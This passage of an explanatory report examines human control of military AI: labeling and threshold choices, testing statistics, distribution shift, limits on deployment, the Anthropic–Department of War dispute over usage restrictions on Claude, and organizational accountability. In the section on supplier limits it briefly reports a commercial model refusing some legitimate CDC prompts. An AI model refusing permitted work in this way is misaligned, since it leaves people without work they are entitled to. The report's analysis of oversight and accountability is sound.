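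Their report is better evidence of where buyers could exercise control than of whether they do. It draws on public documents, a closed workshop and interviews, and says it was difficult to establish how states build their promises about responsible AI into purchases.

In a small civilian study, *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (2026), Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues interviewed eight AI experts and analyzed the diaries of two engineers who had built a customer-support chatbot. Technical teams, product managers and compliance staff kept renegotiating the requirements instead of fixing them at the start. If military projects work the same way, a requirement may result from several compromises, and it may be hard to say afterwards who decided it.

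### Examples and labels

Every label in a training set is someone's decision about what a thing is or who a person is. The most disputed case is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to identify suspected members of armed groups. Fortune (2024) summarized the account of Israeli intelligence sources, who said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad operatives from photos, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections. The training data also included some civil defense workers. Lavender then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many of these characteristics they shared.

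If the developers counted those civil defense workers as operatives, the model would have learned to treat a rescue worker's habits as signs of membership. An officer reviewing its output would have seen a high score but not the labeling decision behind it.

The Israeli military rejects this description. In a statement quoted by The Conversation, it said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. Outsiders cannot inspect the data to settle the matter. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

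Anyone can inspect the labels in a public dataset. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, checked 33,771 images one by one from a collection for training software to spot landmines on the surface. The images show replicas of two small mines, the "Butterfly" and the "Starfish". Some visible mines had no marking, and some markings enclosed empty ground. In one part of the collection, the codes for the two types were swapped.

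The group corrected the collection's labels by hand, adding 3,134 markings and removing 1,930 in the training images alone. They then trained five versions of the same detector twice, once with the old labels and once with the new. On the same test, graded with the corrected labels, the average score rose from 60 to 87.5 out of 100. The score combines how many mines a detector finds with how few false alarms it gives. During training, an unmarked mine counts as harmless ground, so the people who skipped those mines had in effect taught the software to skip similar ones.

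Developers also decide which places and conditions to include in the training data. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) used a flight simulator to test the effect of this choice. They trained six copies of a detector to find things such as pedestrians and vehicles in aerial images of a city. One copy learned from 1,000 images in clear weather, and the other five each learned from 1,000 images dominated by either rain, snow, fog, dust or falling leaves. They then tested all six on images that mixed several kinds of weather.

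The clear-weather copy found 62 percent of the objects in clear weather but 14 percent in the hardest mixed test. In an easier mixed test it found 27 percent, while the five other copies each found 53 to 55 percent. Including some bad weather in the training images therefore roughly doubled the share of objects a detector found in that easier test, even though none of the copies had trained on that mixture.

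No training set covers everything, but developers can say what theirs leaves out. The Center for War Studies' *Map of Practices* (2025), which collects advice from experts in law, technology, the armed forces and civil society, asks for representative data and a written record of known gaps and biases. *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the CCW expert group by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, warns that developers can reduce such bias but not eliminate it. Recording a gap does not remove it, but a commander who knows that the training images contain no snow can avoid using the system in snowy conditions.

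### Where to set the alarm

A trained detector usually gives each object a score, and someone has to set the alarm threshold, which is the minimum score that raises a flag. Suppose the launcher software scans 10,000 objects, of which 20 are launchers.

With a lenient threshold, it detects 95 percent of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the 9,980 other objects, so it flags 19 launchers and about 100 other objects. With a strict threshold, it detects 80 percent of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the other objects, so it flags 16 launchers and about 10 other objects.

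| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged, of 20 | 19 | 16 |
| Launchers missed | 1 | 4 |
| Other objects flagged | about 100 | about 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 16% | about 62% |
| Reviewer's position | in the loop | in the loop |

A reviewer with two hours has about one minute for each flag under the lenient threshold and more than four and a half minutes under the strict one. Under the lenient threshold, five flags in six are wrong, so the work is tiring, but the reviewer learns to be suspicious. Under the strict one, most flags are right, which may encourage *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

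Even so, the strict threshold may be safer for truck drivers. A reviewer who approves one false flag in ten would approve about ten false flags under the lenient threshold and one under the strict threshold. No reviewer, however careful, can catch the launchers the software misses, because the software never shows them.

Moving from the lenient to the strict threshold avoids about 90 false alarms but misses three more launchers. Whoever chooses the strict threshold is therefore also judging that missing one launcher is less bad than about 30 false alarms. A commander might well disagree with that judgment, but would first have to know that someone had made it.

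*Map of Practices* contains no figure of this kind, and armies rarely publish theirs. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI, cites reporting by +972 Magazine that the Israeli military considered a misidentification rate of about 10 percent tolerable for Lavender. If that figure refers to the people the system marked, someone had accepted, before any officer looked at a name, that about 100 of every 1,000 would be the wrong people.

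For their landmine tests, Lekhak and colleagues chose thresholds that balance false alarms and missed mines. They say that users in the field should instead choose thresholds according to the consequences of each error, which are more inspection work after a false alarm and a mine left in the ground after a miss.

A designer can set the threshold but not the share of flags that will be right, because that also depends on how many launchers there are. If 200 of the 10,000 objects were launchers, the lenient threshold would produce 190 correct flags and 98 wrong ones, so about 66 percent would be right. If there were two launchers, only about 2 percent of the flags would be right. The Patriot batteries had the same problem in 2003 because real missiles were so rare.

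### What the reviewer sees

Someone also designs the reviewer's screen. It could show "Launcher: 91", or it could show the image, its age, and three ordinary trucks that the software rates as similar. The number means a 91 percent chance of being right only if the developers have compared such scores with actual results, though reviewers could read it that way regardless. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that the way a decision-support system frames a choice may undermine careful judgment, whether or not its advice is correct.

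In *Map of Practices*, experts say developers should design the interface with its future users during research and development, and test how people work with it as well as how the software performs. Users should be able to tell when the system is not working as planned. One expert pointed out that developers can build limits on area or target type into an interface only if somebody has thought of them beforehand.

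But a correct on-screen warning does not always change the outcome. On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. It killed at least 175 people, most of them children, according to US officials who spoke to The Intercept (2026). They said a preliminary military investigation had found that the military used long-outdated coordinates and mistook the school for part of an adjacent naval base.

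The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN in July that the Pentagon's software for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". If their account is accurate, the software's designers had foreseen this kind of error. They could also have made the software withhold a target until someone had rechecked it, although officials in a hurry might have found a way around that too. An old record is enough to explain the mistake, whether or not an AI model was also involved.

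### Built to specification, or fit for the task

Engineers test whether a system meets its specification (*verification*) and whether it is fit for the real task in the conditions where people will use it (*validation*).

A system can meet its specification even when the specification does not suit the situation. This happened when the Patriot computer classified the Tornado just as its programmers had specified.

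The customer-support chatbot had a milder version of the same problem. Suksakul and colleagues' first prototype drew its answers from the product manuals, as intended. Those answers often differed from what the support staff did to solve a problem, so the team rebuilt the chatbot around procedures written by people. They found the mismatch at the prototype stage, long before it could do much damage.

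Verification also depends on having correct answers to check against. In the landmine study, five detectors trained on the corrected labels scored an average of 87.5 out of 100 on the Italian test images when the researchers graded them with the corrected labels. The same detections scored 43 when graded with the old labels. A buyer who had only the old labels might have turned down a good detector.

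The US directive on autonomy in weapons requires verification, validation and realistic operational tests. For some conventional systems, engineers can also prove mathematically that a design meets its specification. Goussac and Boulanin report that such methods are hard to apply to machine learning, so armies rely mainly on simulations and field trials, which provide only partial evidence. A buyer must then either wait until a system meets the established standard or look for a new standard that it can meet.

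### How much a clean test record proves

The simplest case is a system that has passed every trial. Let *p* be the unknown chance that it fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high failure rate would make a long clean record unlikely, so testers can rule out any rate that would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies:

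(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Solving this gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). When *n* is large, this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

A run of 300 trials without a failure supports a failure rate below about 1 percent, and a run of 3,000 supports a rate below about 0.1 percent. If one failure occurs in *n* trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so testers need roughly 475 trials to support the same 1 percent.

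Testing for rare events takes many trials. To support an error rate of one in a million, which might still have been too high for Patriot, testers would need about three million trials without an error. In the launcher example, a field trial with 10,000 objects contains only 20 launchers. Even if the software found all 20, that would support only a miss rate below about 14 percent.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, and test images often are not. The landmine images are video frames, and neighboring frames may show the same mine on the same patch of grass. The Italian test set has 3,743 images from six folders of video frames, so it is equivalent to somewhere between six and 3,743 independent trials.

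The other assumption is that the trials are representative of the conditions of use. Suppose the launcher software passed 300 trials, all in clear weather, and the army then sends it to a region where 30 percent of its flights will be in fog. The trials still support a failure rate below 1 percent in clear weather, but they didn't measure the rate in fog, which could in principle be 100 percent. The upper bound across all flights is then 0.7 × 1 percent plus 0.3 × 100 percent, or about 31 percent. Engineering judgment, not the 300 trials, is the reason nobody expects the software to fail on every flight in fog.

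Simulation lets testers run thousands of flights in fog cheaply. Stop Killer Robots objected in its statement that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave. Simulation is more useful for finding faults than this suggests, since Ngu and colleagues found a large one using simulation alone. The objection is much stronger against using simulation to show that a system has no faults, because a clean record in a simulator supports a bound on the failure rate only for conditions that match the simulator's.

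### From Italy to the United States

The landmine study shows how much performance can fall when conditions change. Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 detectors, from nine design families, on 22,756 images from Italy. They used other Italian images to choose the best version of each detector and set its threshold. They then tested every detector on Italian images not used in either step, and on 4,436 images from the United States. The American images differed in vegetation, slope, camera angle and distance, and in the size and color of the mines.

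All 35 detectors found a smaller share of the mines in the United States. In Italy, they had found between 70 and 85 percent. In the United States, they found between 18 and 68 percent. Three of them show different sides of the result:

| Detector | Mines found, Italy | Mines found, US | Flags that were right, Italy | Flags that were right, US | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 85% | 40% | 92% | 46% | 401 |
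| RF-DETR-Large | 81% | 68% | 93% | 88% | 22 |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 76% | 36% | 91% | 98% | 109 |

YOLOv12-Small found the most mines in Italy, and a buyer who tested only there would probably have chosen it. RF-DETR-Large was a little worse in Italy and far better in the United States, but it was the slowest of all 35 detectors. Requiring at least 100 images per second on the study's processor would have excluded the three detectors that found the most mines in the United States. A speed requirement can therefore affect how many mines a detector misses in a new place.

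D-FINE-XLarge is the most worrying model for anyone who relies on a reviewer. In the United States, 98 percent of its flags were right, a higher share than in Italy, but it missed almost two mines in three. A reviewer checking those flags would have had good reason to trust it. The simulated weather tests had a similar result. When Ngu and colleagues added rules that discard doubtful detections, the share of the clear-weather copy's detections that were correct in the hardest test rose from 16 to 54 percent, but the share of objects it found stayed at about 13 percent.

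A different threshold would not have fully restored the detectors' performance, because the combined score, which covers the whole range of thresholds, also fell for every detector. For YOLOv12-Small it fell from 91 to 47. Lowering the threshold for the United States would have recovered some of the missed mines but caused more false alarms.

The study covers only replicas of two types of mine and one move between two countries, and so many things changed at once that nobody can say which caused the drop in performance. Still, such a drop is not unusual. Lekhak and colleagues cite an earlier drone study in which accuracy fell from 99.3 to 71.5 percent when researchers used images completely withheld from training. They conclude that such software can help people decide where to inspect, but cannot by itself establish that an area is safe.

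A new landscape changes the software's input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout are different. It distinguishes this from a change in what a label means. In the launcher example, the enemy might start hiding rockets in ordinary farm trucks. The trucks would look the same as in the training images, but "harmless" would no longer be the right label, and more images with the old labels would only make the software more confident in the wrong answer.

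Software can also monitor a model after fielding and warn when its inputs no longer resemble the training data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that people tend to judge these monitors by their accuracy and overlook how long they take. A warning that arrives after an attack can only help later missions.

### When the developers retrain the model

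If a model performs poorly in a new place, developers can retrain it on images from that place. The retrained model has its own failure rate, and a model that has learned to recognize launchers in snow may have become worse at recognizing them in sand. Testers therefore have to start counting trials without a failure from zero again, unless they can show that the new model behaves much like the old one, in which case the earlier trials still count for something.

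Retraining is becoming routine. Goussac and Boulanin describe contracts for "AI as a service", in which the supplier keeps updating a model, usually through the cloud. Britain now prefers to field a basic version of a system early and improve it in use. This gets fixes to users sooner, but it is hard to combine with a long series of trials on a finished product.

Frequent updates also make it easier to pass a test by luck. A model that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 independent trials without a failure. If a supplier submits 20 such versions, each for its own 300 trials, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one passes. A buyer who saw only that version's clean record would be wrong to trust the 1 percent bound on its failure rate. To rely on the bound, the buyer needs to know how many versions failed and needs fresh test cases that the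 supplier has not seen.

The experts consulted by the Center for War Studies suggested several precautions. Armies should treat an update as a possible source of new problems, limit how long they use a system without retesting it, and order new tests when it no longer meets its requirements. One expert wanted contracts that oblige the supplier to modify a system at no extra cost if changes in its performance reduce human control. (Whether a state must also repeat its legal review after an update is a separate question.)

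### Facts that exist only on the day

Better requirements, data and tests would have prevented many of the errors described so far. But some facts do not exist yet when developers and testers do their work. Testers can find out how the software reacts to a bus, if they think of it, but nobody can know in advance whether a launcher will be standing next to a full bus or whether its crew will be trying to surrender.

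The same is true of the legal judgment that harm to civilians would not be excessive. It depends on how many civilians are nearby and what the attack is expected to achieve, and both can change within hours. A launcher that threatens a whole brigade in the morning may threaten nobody by the evening, yet look the same on camera.

Facts can also go out of date, as the Minab school shows. Even perfect software for recognizing buildings might not have helped, because what mattered was who was using the building that day. Wood and colleagues similarly argue that one can rarely tell from a military AI system alone whether a use of it is permissible, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter far more.

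Designers can prepare for some of this by making old records expire, having the software check for people near a target, and preventing it from working in untested conditions. Users have to handle the rest. They must either find out the facts on the day of use or confine the system to places and times where the facts they cannot find out are unlikely to matter.

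## Rules of engagement and limits on deployment

Confining a system to suitable places and times is more the commander's job than the designer's. Armed forces have long set similar limits on soldiers through orders given in advance, because no general can supervise every shot.

### What rules of engagement contain

The Nautilus Institute's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* quotes NATO and US military definitions of rules of engagement as directives from a "competent military authority" on when and within what limits forces may fight. The rules set out whom a unit may treat as hostile, when it may fire in self-defense, which weapons it may use, and which actions need a senior officer's permission. One such rule, on self-defense, allowed the Patriot crew to fire at the Tornado. The rules are often stricter than the law of armed conflict for political reasons, but they cannot permit what the law forbids.

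Political leaders usually approve the rules for an operation, and commanders pass them down. A commander can generally tighten the rules for the troops below but needs permission from above to relax them. The United States also has standing rules, which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, issues as an instruction. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for military lawyers, contains only extracts from these rules because the full text is secret. Outsiders therefore often cannot find out how an army limits a particular weapon.

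Lawyers and officers write these rules for people, who can interpret them, but software needs them turned into settings. "Attack rocket launchers east of the river until six o'clock" translates fairly well into a target description, a line on a map and a timer. "Fire only at those who show hostile intent" does not translate well, so a commander whose rules include a phrase like that must either leave the judgment to a person or send the system only where that judgment is unlikely to be needed.

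*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* calls limiting the circumstances of use "context control" and treats it as a way to make a weapon's behavior more predictable. Most proposals, including the draft text of the CCW expert group, include limits on target type, area, duration and number of engagements, along with the ability to deactivate the system.

### What each limit bounds

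Suppose the army with the launcher-finding software now puts it in an armed drone that attacks without asking a reviewer.

A limit on **target type** restricts the drone to rocket launchers, which narrows the kinds of mistake it can make. It should ignore a farmer on foot, but it may attack a truck that looks like a launcher. The limit works best for objects with few civilian counterparts, such as warships, and badly for vehicles. It also does not protect a crew trying to surrender beside a real launcher, because the launcher is a permitted target even though the attack would be unlawful.

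The **area** determines who is exposed to the drone's mistakes. Commanders can choose a place they have watched for days, or one that civilians have left. But the drone must be able to determine its position to stay inside the area, and an enemy may send it outside by jamming or falsifying satellite navigation. Even if the drone stays inside, fragments can land outside. Civilians may also enter the area after the commander has approved it, for instance because fighting elsewhere has closed their usual road.

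**Duration** limits how old the commander's information can get. A timer is simple and hard to spoof, so this limit seldom fails for technical reasons, but it does fail when the situation changes faster than the commander assumed. Six hours may be short for open sea but far too long for a road junction, where a column of refugees could arrive within an hour.

A cap on the **number of engagements** limits how many mistaken attacks the drone can make, whatever the reason. But it doesn't limit the harm from each one, and a strike on a full bus counts as a single engagement. If the cap applies to each drone, a fleet of 20 with a cap of two can attack 40 times. Someone must also define an engagement, which raises the same difficulty that Roff and Moyes had with "attack", since three missiles fired at one convoy could count as one or three.

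The **ability to deactivate** the drone limits how long a mistake can continue. It puts a person partly back on the loop, though this person may watch the mission as a whole rather than each attack. Deactivation works only if someone notices that something is wrong and the signal gets through. Wood and colleagues describe "last mile targeting", in which software may take over when a weapon loses its connection to its operator, so nobody can call the weapon back while it acts by itself.

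### A worked example

Civilian trucks that resemble launchers appear in the region at a rate of 0.5 per square kilometer per hour. Tests suggest that the drone wrongly attacks 2 percent of them. The expected number of wrong engagements is then

rate of appearance × area × duration × error rate.

For a mission over 10 square kilometers and 6 hours, this is 0.5 × 10 × 6 × 0.02 = 0.6. For one over 2 square kilometers and 1 hour, it is 0.5 × 2 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.02.

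| | 10 km² for 6 hours | 2 km² for 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| Similar civilian trucks expected | 30 | 1 |
| Expected wrong engagements, if the error rate is 2% | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Chance of at least one, if mistakes are independent | about 45% | about 2% |
| Expected wrong engagements, if the error rate is really 20% | 6 | 0.2 |
| Most wrong engagements possible with a cap of two | 2 | 2 |

An expected number of 0.6 means about 60 wrongly attacked trucks in 100 such missions. The tighter limits would reduce that to about two.

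Much of that improvement comes from searching less. The smaller mission covers one thirtieth of the area-hours, so it will also find one thirtieth as many launchers if they are spread evenly. Thirty small missions would bring the expected number back to 0.6. Tight limits reduce the harm per launcher found only if the commander uses them to choose the two square kilometers with the least traffic, or to look again before each new mission.

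The calculation also depends on estimates of how often the drone attacks similar trucks and how many of those trucks will be in the area. If the true attack rate is 20 percent, perhaps because the testers never saw the local models, the expected number attacked on the large mission is 6, ten times the figure the commander approved. If a market day triples the number of trucks, the expected harm also triples. The landmine detectors did much worse in the United States than in Italy, so a mistake of this size is plausible.

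The cap does not depend on either estimate. A drone limited to two attacks can attack at most two trucks, even if it mistakes every truck in the region for a launcher. Engineers can verify the cap by checking a counter, which is much easier than measuring how a model behaves in a place where nobody has tested it.

A cap is most useful when mistakes come in clusters. Suppose the 2 percent is an average over all conditions, and the drone makes no mistakes on 49 missions out of 50 but on the fiftieth, in unusual light, attacks every similar truck it meets. The expected number is still 0.6 per mission, so the commander could not tell from it that such a mission was possible. The drone would attack about 30 trucks on that mission, and a cap of two would prevent at least 28 of those attacks.

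Deactivation also helps, but less reliably. At the real error rate of 20 percent, the large mission would produce about one wrong engagement an hour. If the crew needed 20 minutes to learn of the first one and shut the drone down, it would make another third of a mistake on average in that time, for an expected total of 1.3 instead of 6. If the crew learned of the first mistake only from the next day's news, deactivation would not prevent any of the others.

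Commanders may resist the cap because it lets a third launcher escape. Worse, two false targets may use up the cap before the drone reaches any launcher, and commanders would naturally ask for a higher one.

### Limits in the machine and limits on paper

Some of these limits are built into the machine, and others exist only as orders. The Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting aircraft that the Dutch advisory councils discussed, is subject to both kinds.

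The Harpy's firmest limit is on the number of engagements. It carries one warhead and destroys itself in the attack, so no change of settings can let it attack twice. Fuel likewise sets an upper bound on duration. The limit on search area is less firm because it is a setting. The aircraft will follow the programmed pattern, so the limit depends on the rules about who may program the pattern and who checks it. The limit on target type is partly physical and partly a setting. The Harpy homes in on radar signals, so it cannot pursue a vehicle that emits none, but people choose which signals it will accept.

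Orders have to set the limits that the weapon's design does not. A Harpy cannot distinguish a matching radar in an empty field from one beside a hospital. A commander can forbid launches when friendly radars are operating in the area, but the weapon does not enforce the rule, so a crew that forgets it or has old information can still launch. Orders also determine how many Harpies a unit sends, and therefore how many attacks are possible, since each aircraft can attack once. Operators cannot halt an attack after activation, so every order about a Harpy has to take effect before then.

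Orders are weaker than physical limits but easier to adapt. A commander can change an order in minutes when civilians move into an area, whereas a limit built into the hardware stays the same even when circumstances change.

### Limits that suppliers set

Companies that keep updating the AI models they supply may also limit what customers do with them. They can train a model to refuse certain requests, add software that detects and blocks some uses, or prohibit uses by contract. These limits usually apply to what a model is used for, since a supplier rarely knows where or when a customer will use it.

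Anthropic uses all of these methods for the commercial version of Claude, its language model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a different arrangement for Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. Claude Gov's monitoring software gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot intervene. The court found the usage policy for military work to be "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot enforce it technically and does not directly see how the military uses the model. Like an order about where to launch a Harpy, the policy depends on people complying with it.

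Technical restrictions can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) asked the company to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two exclusions.

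On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, extended the demand to every contract for AI services. In the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), he ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to these contracts within 180 days. He also wanted models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

The department argued that vendors should not control military operations. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on 24 February that other vendors would never hold "veto power" over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Officials also worried that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit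 Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the court's opinion at length, describes a memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had raised this doubt by questioning a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he defended both exceptions. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defense, but that today's models are not reliable enough for them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability and that the department had not accepted. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine legally purchased records of people's movements and web browsing into a detailed picture of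 anyone's life. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) described both exceptions as limits on "high-level usage areas" that left operational decisions to the military.

The exception for weapons resembles a manufacturer's load limit, in that the supplier has tested the product and may know better than the buyer how it fails. The law already forbids weapons too unreliable to use lawfully, as the department could reply, but under an "any lawful use" clause the buyer alone would judge whether the model is reliable enough. The exception for surveillance is harder to defend on grounds of expertise, because it rests on a view of what the law ought to forbid. A company may still decline to take part, but testing a model does not give it special authority on civil liberties.

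Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, saying the latest contract language made "virtually no progress" on its two concerns, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026). On the day of the deadline, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI became public within hours.

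Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. She also noted that Anthropic had no back door into deployed models, and that the government conceded the company's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

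On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. The majority held that the company's motives did not matter and that the department had excluded it for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. According to Bot Mutiny, the judges accepted that a supplier without a remote off switch can still shape a model through training, because the department needs new versions and cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Hegseth's own strategy supports that point by calling for the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

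Both rulings remained in effect in November 2026, so Claude was still excluded under the 2018 law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

Neither ruling gives a supplier the right to bind the military. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its vendor, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it switch to another. The remaining dispute is whether the government may also treat a refusal as a security threat. Thayer (2026), writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for a think tank that supports the department's position, accepts that a company may decline the government's business but objects to one that supplies critical technology while reserving control over its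 lawful military uses. Henderson was concerned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same designation.

In practice, a supplier's limit lasts only while the customer accepts it, and a customer with other vendors to choose from can avoid it by switching. A limit covering every model the military buys would have to come from the department's own rules or from Congress.

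## Organizational accountability

Limits on a system work only if someone in the organization that uses it keeps to them, notices when they fail and has to explain why. *Institutional control* is the control an organization exercises in this way through its rules, approvals, reviews, records and sanctions. It gets the most attention after something goes wrong, when people want to know who was responsible and whether it could happen again.

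### Many hands and the nearest human

Suppose the launcher-finding software flags a farm truck, the reviewer approves the flag, and a missile kills the driver. The contractor who labeled the training images followed instructions. The engineer who chose the lenient threshold had orders to miss as few launchers as possible. The testers reported honestly on trials in clear weather, the commander relied on their report, and the reviewer had one minute to check the flag. Each of them contributed to the death, but each can point to someone else whose decision seems to have mattered more. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials.

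People usually deserve blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen and prevented it. In a large organization, often one person can foresee a harm and another has the power to prevent it. The engineer could have prevented the death by setting a stricter threshold, but knew nothing about this truck. The reviewer could see the truck and reject the flag, but could not get more time or a better image.

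Blame for a failure tends to fall on whoever acted last. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. After ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, the pilots stalled the aircraft. Elish found that public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to the automation, which had left them out of practice and then returned control to them when something had gone wrong.

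A later case shows how differently two institutions can treat the same failure. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver being distracted by her phone. But it also criticized Uber for weak risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency caused by automation, and it noted that the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

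The driver did look away, so she was not just a scapegoat. Elish's point is about how much of the blame operators should bear, and someone who accepts it can still hold them responsible for what they could have done with the time and information they had. There is also a risk that no individual is held responsible. If a spokesperson says "the system failed", the organization may pay compensation while everyone who made a bad decision keeps making similar ones.

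### Owners, powers and records

The usual remedy is to settle in advance who will answer for which decision. For the launcher software, the list might look like this:

| Decision | Owner | Power the owner needs | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | Program manager | Reject a version with too many errors of either kind | The setting and the reason for it |
| Training data | Head of the data team | Delay a release until the team fixes a gap | Version of the data, known gaps |
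| Fitness for use | Test director | Refuse to certify | Conditions tested, versions that failed |
| Area, duration and targets | Commander | Shrink or cancel the mission | Limits set, age of the intelligence |
| Each flag | Reviewer | Reject it, or ask for more time | What the screen showed, reason for the decision |
| Continued use | Senior officer outside the program | Withdraw the system | Incidents, changes made since |

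Accountability can fail even in an organization that is trying to improve. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce harm to civilians, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the committee in charge did not name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024, in the plan's final year. Even then, some of the "owners" it named were groups such as "combatant commands", the major US military headquarters. The committee tracked progress with a tool in which offices reported on themselves, and an official described the tool's data as incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff disputed several of these conclusions and said it had verified the commands' reports, but the inspector general could not confirm this.

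Naming a responsible official is not enough either, because an official without staff, money or the right to see the relevant data can do little except take the blame. US law already requires the Pentagon to make one senior civilian official responsible for its policy on civilian casualties, and the Pentagon designated one in 2018.

A reviewer may also have the power to refuse in theory but not in practice. A reviewer who has to justify every rejection to an impatient superior will probably stop rejecting things. If a reviewer has approved 1,000 flags in a row, either the software is excellent or nobody is checking, and it is impossible to tell which from the approvals alone. The army could find out by adding known false flags to the queue, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans.

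Records determine how far back investigators can trace a decision. If the log shows only that a certain user approved a flag at 14:02, they can trace it only to that reviewer. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that AI systems that take actions record the evidence used for each one, any signs of uncertainty at the time, and the rule that authorized it. It also suggests that operators justify important decisions in their own words, but a tired reviewer could easily paste the same sentence every time. The paper is a perspective article and does not test whether such records improve decisions. They would at least show whether a decision relied on outdated evidence, such as a three-year-old image.

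### Reporting and investigating failures

Most failures that kill people follow similar failures that harmed no one. When a reviewer rejects a school bus that the software flagged as a launcher, the reviewer prevents an accident and learns that the software confuses buses with launchers. Unless the reviewer reports this and somebody tells the developers, the next reviewer has to catch the same mistake without warning.

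People report their own mistakes more readily if they don't expect punishment. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Under international aviation rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is likewise to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Keeping blame out of the investigation helps investigators learn what happened, but someone else then has to decide who should be punished or pay compensation. In the Uber case, the safety board could explain the company's failures but had no power to penalize it.

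Finally, someone has to be able to change the system or take it out of use. Uber stopped its road tests after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. It helps if this person's career does not depend on the system's success, so the table places the power to withdraw the software outside the program that built it.

### Three checks and one list

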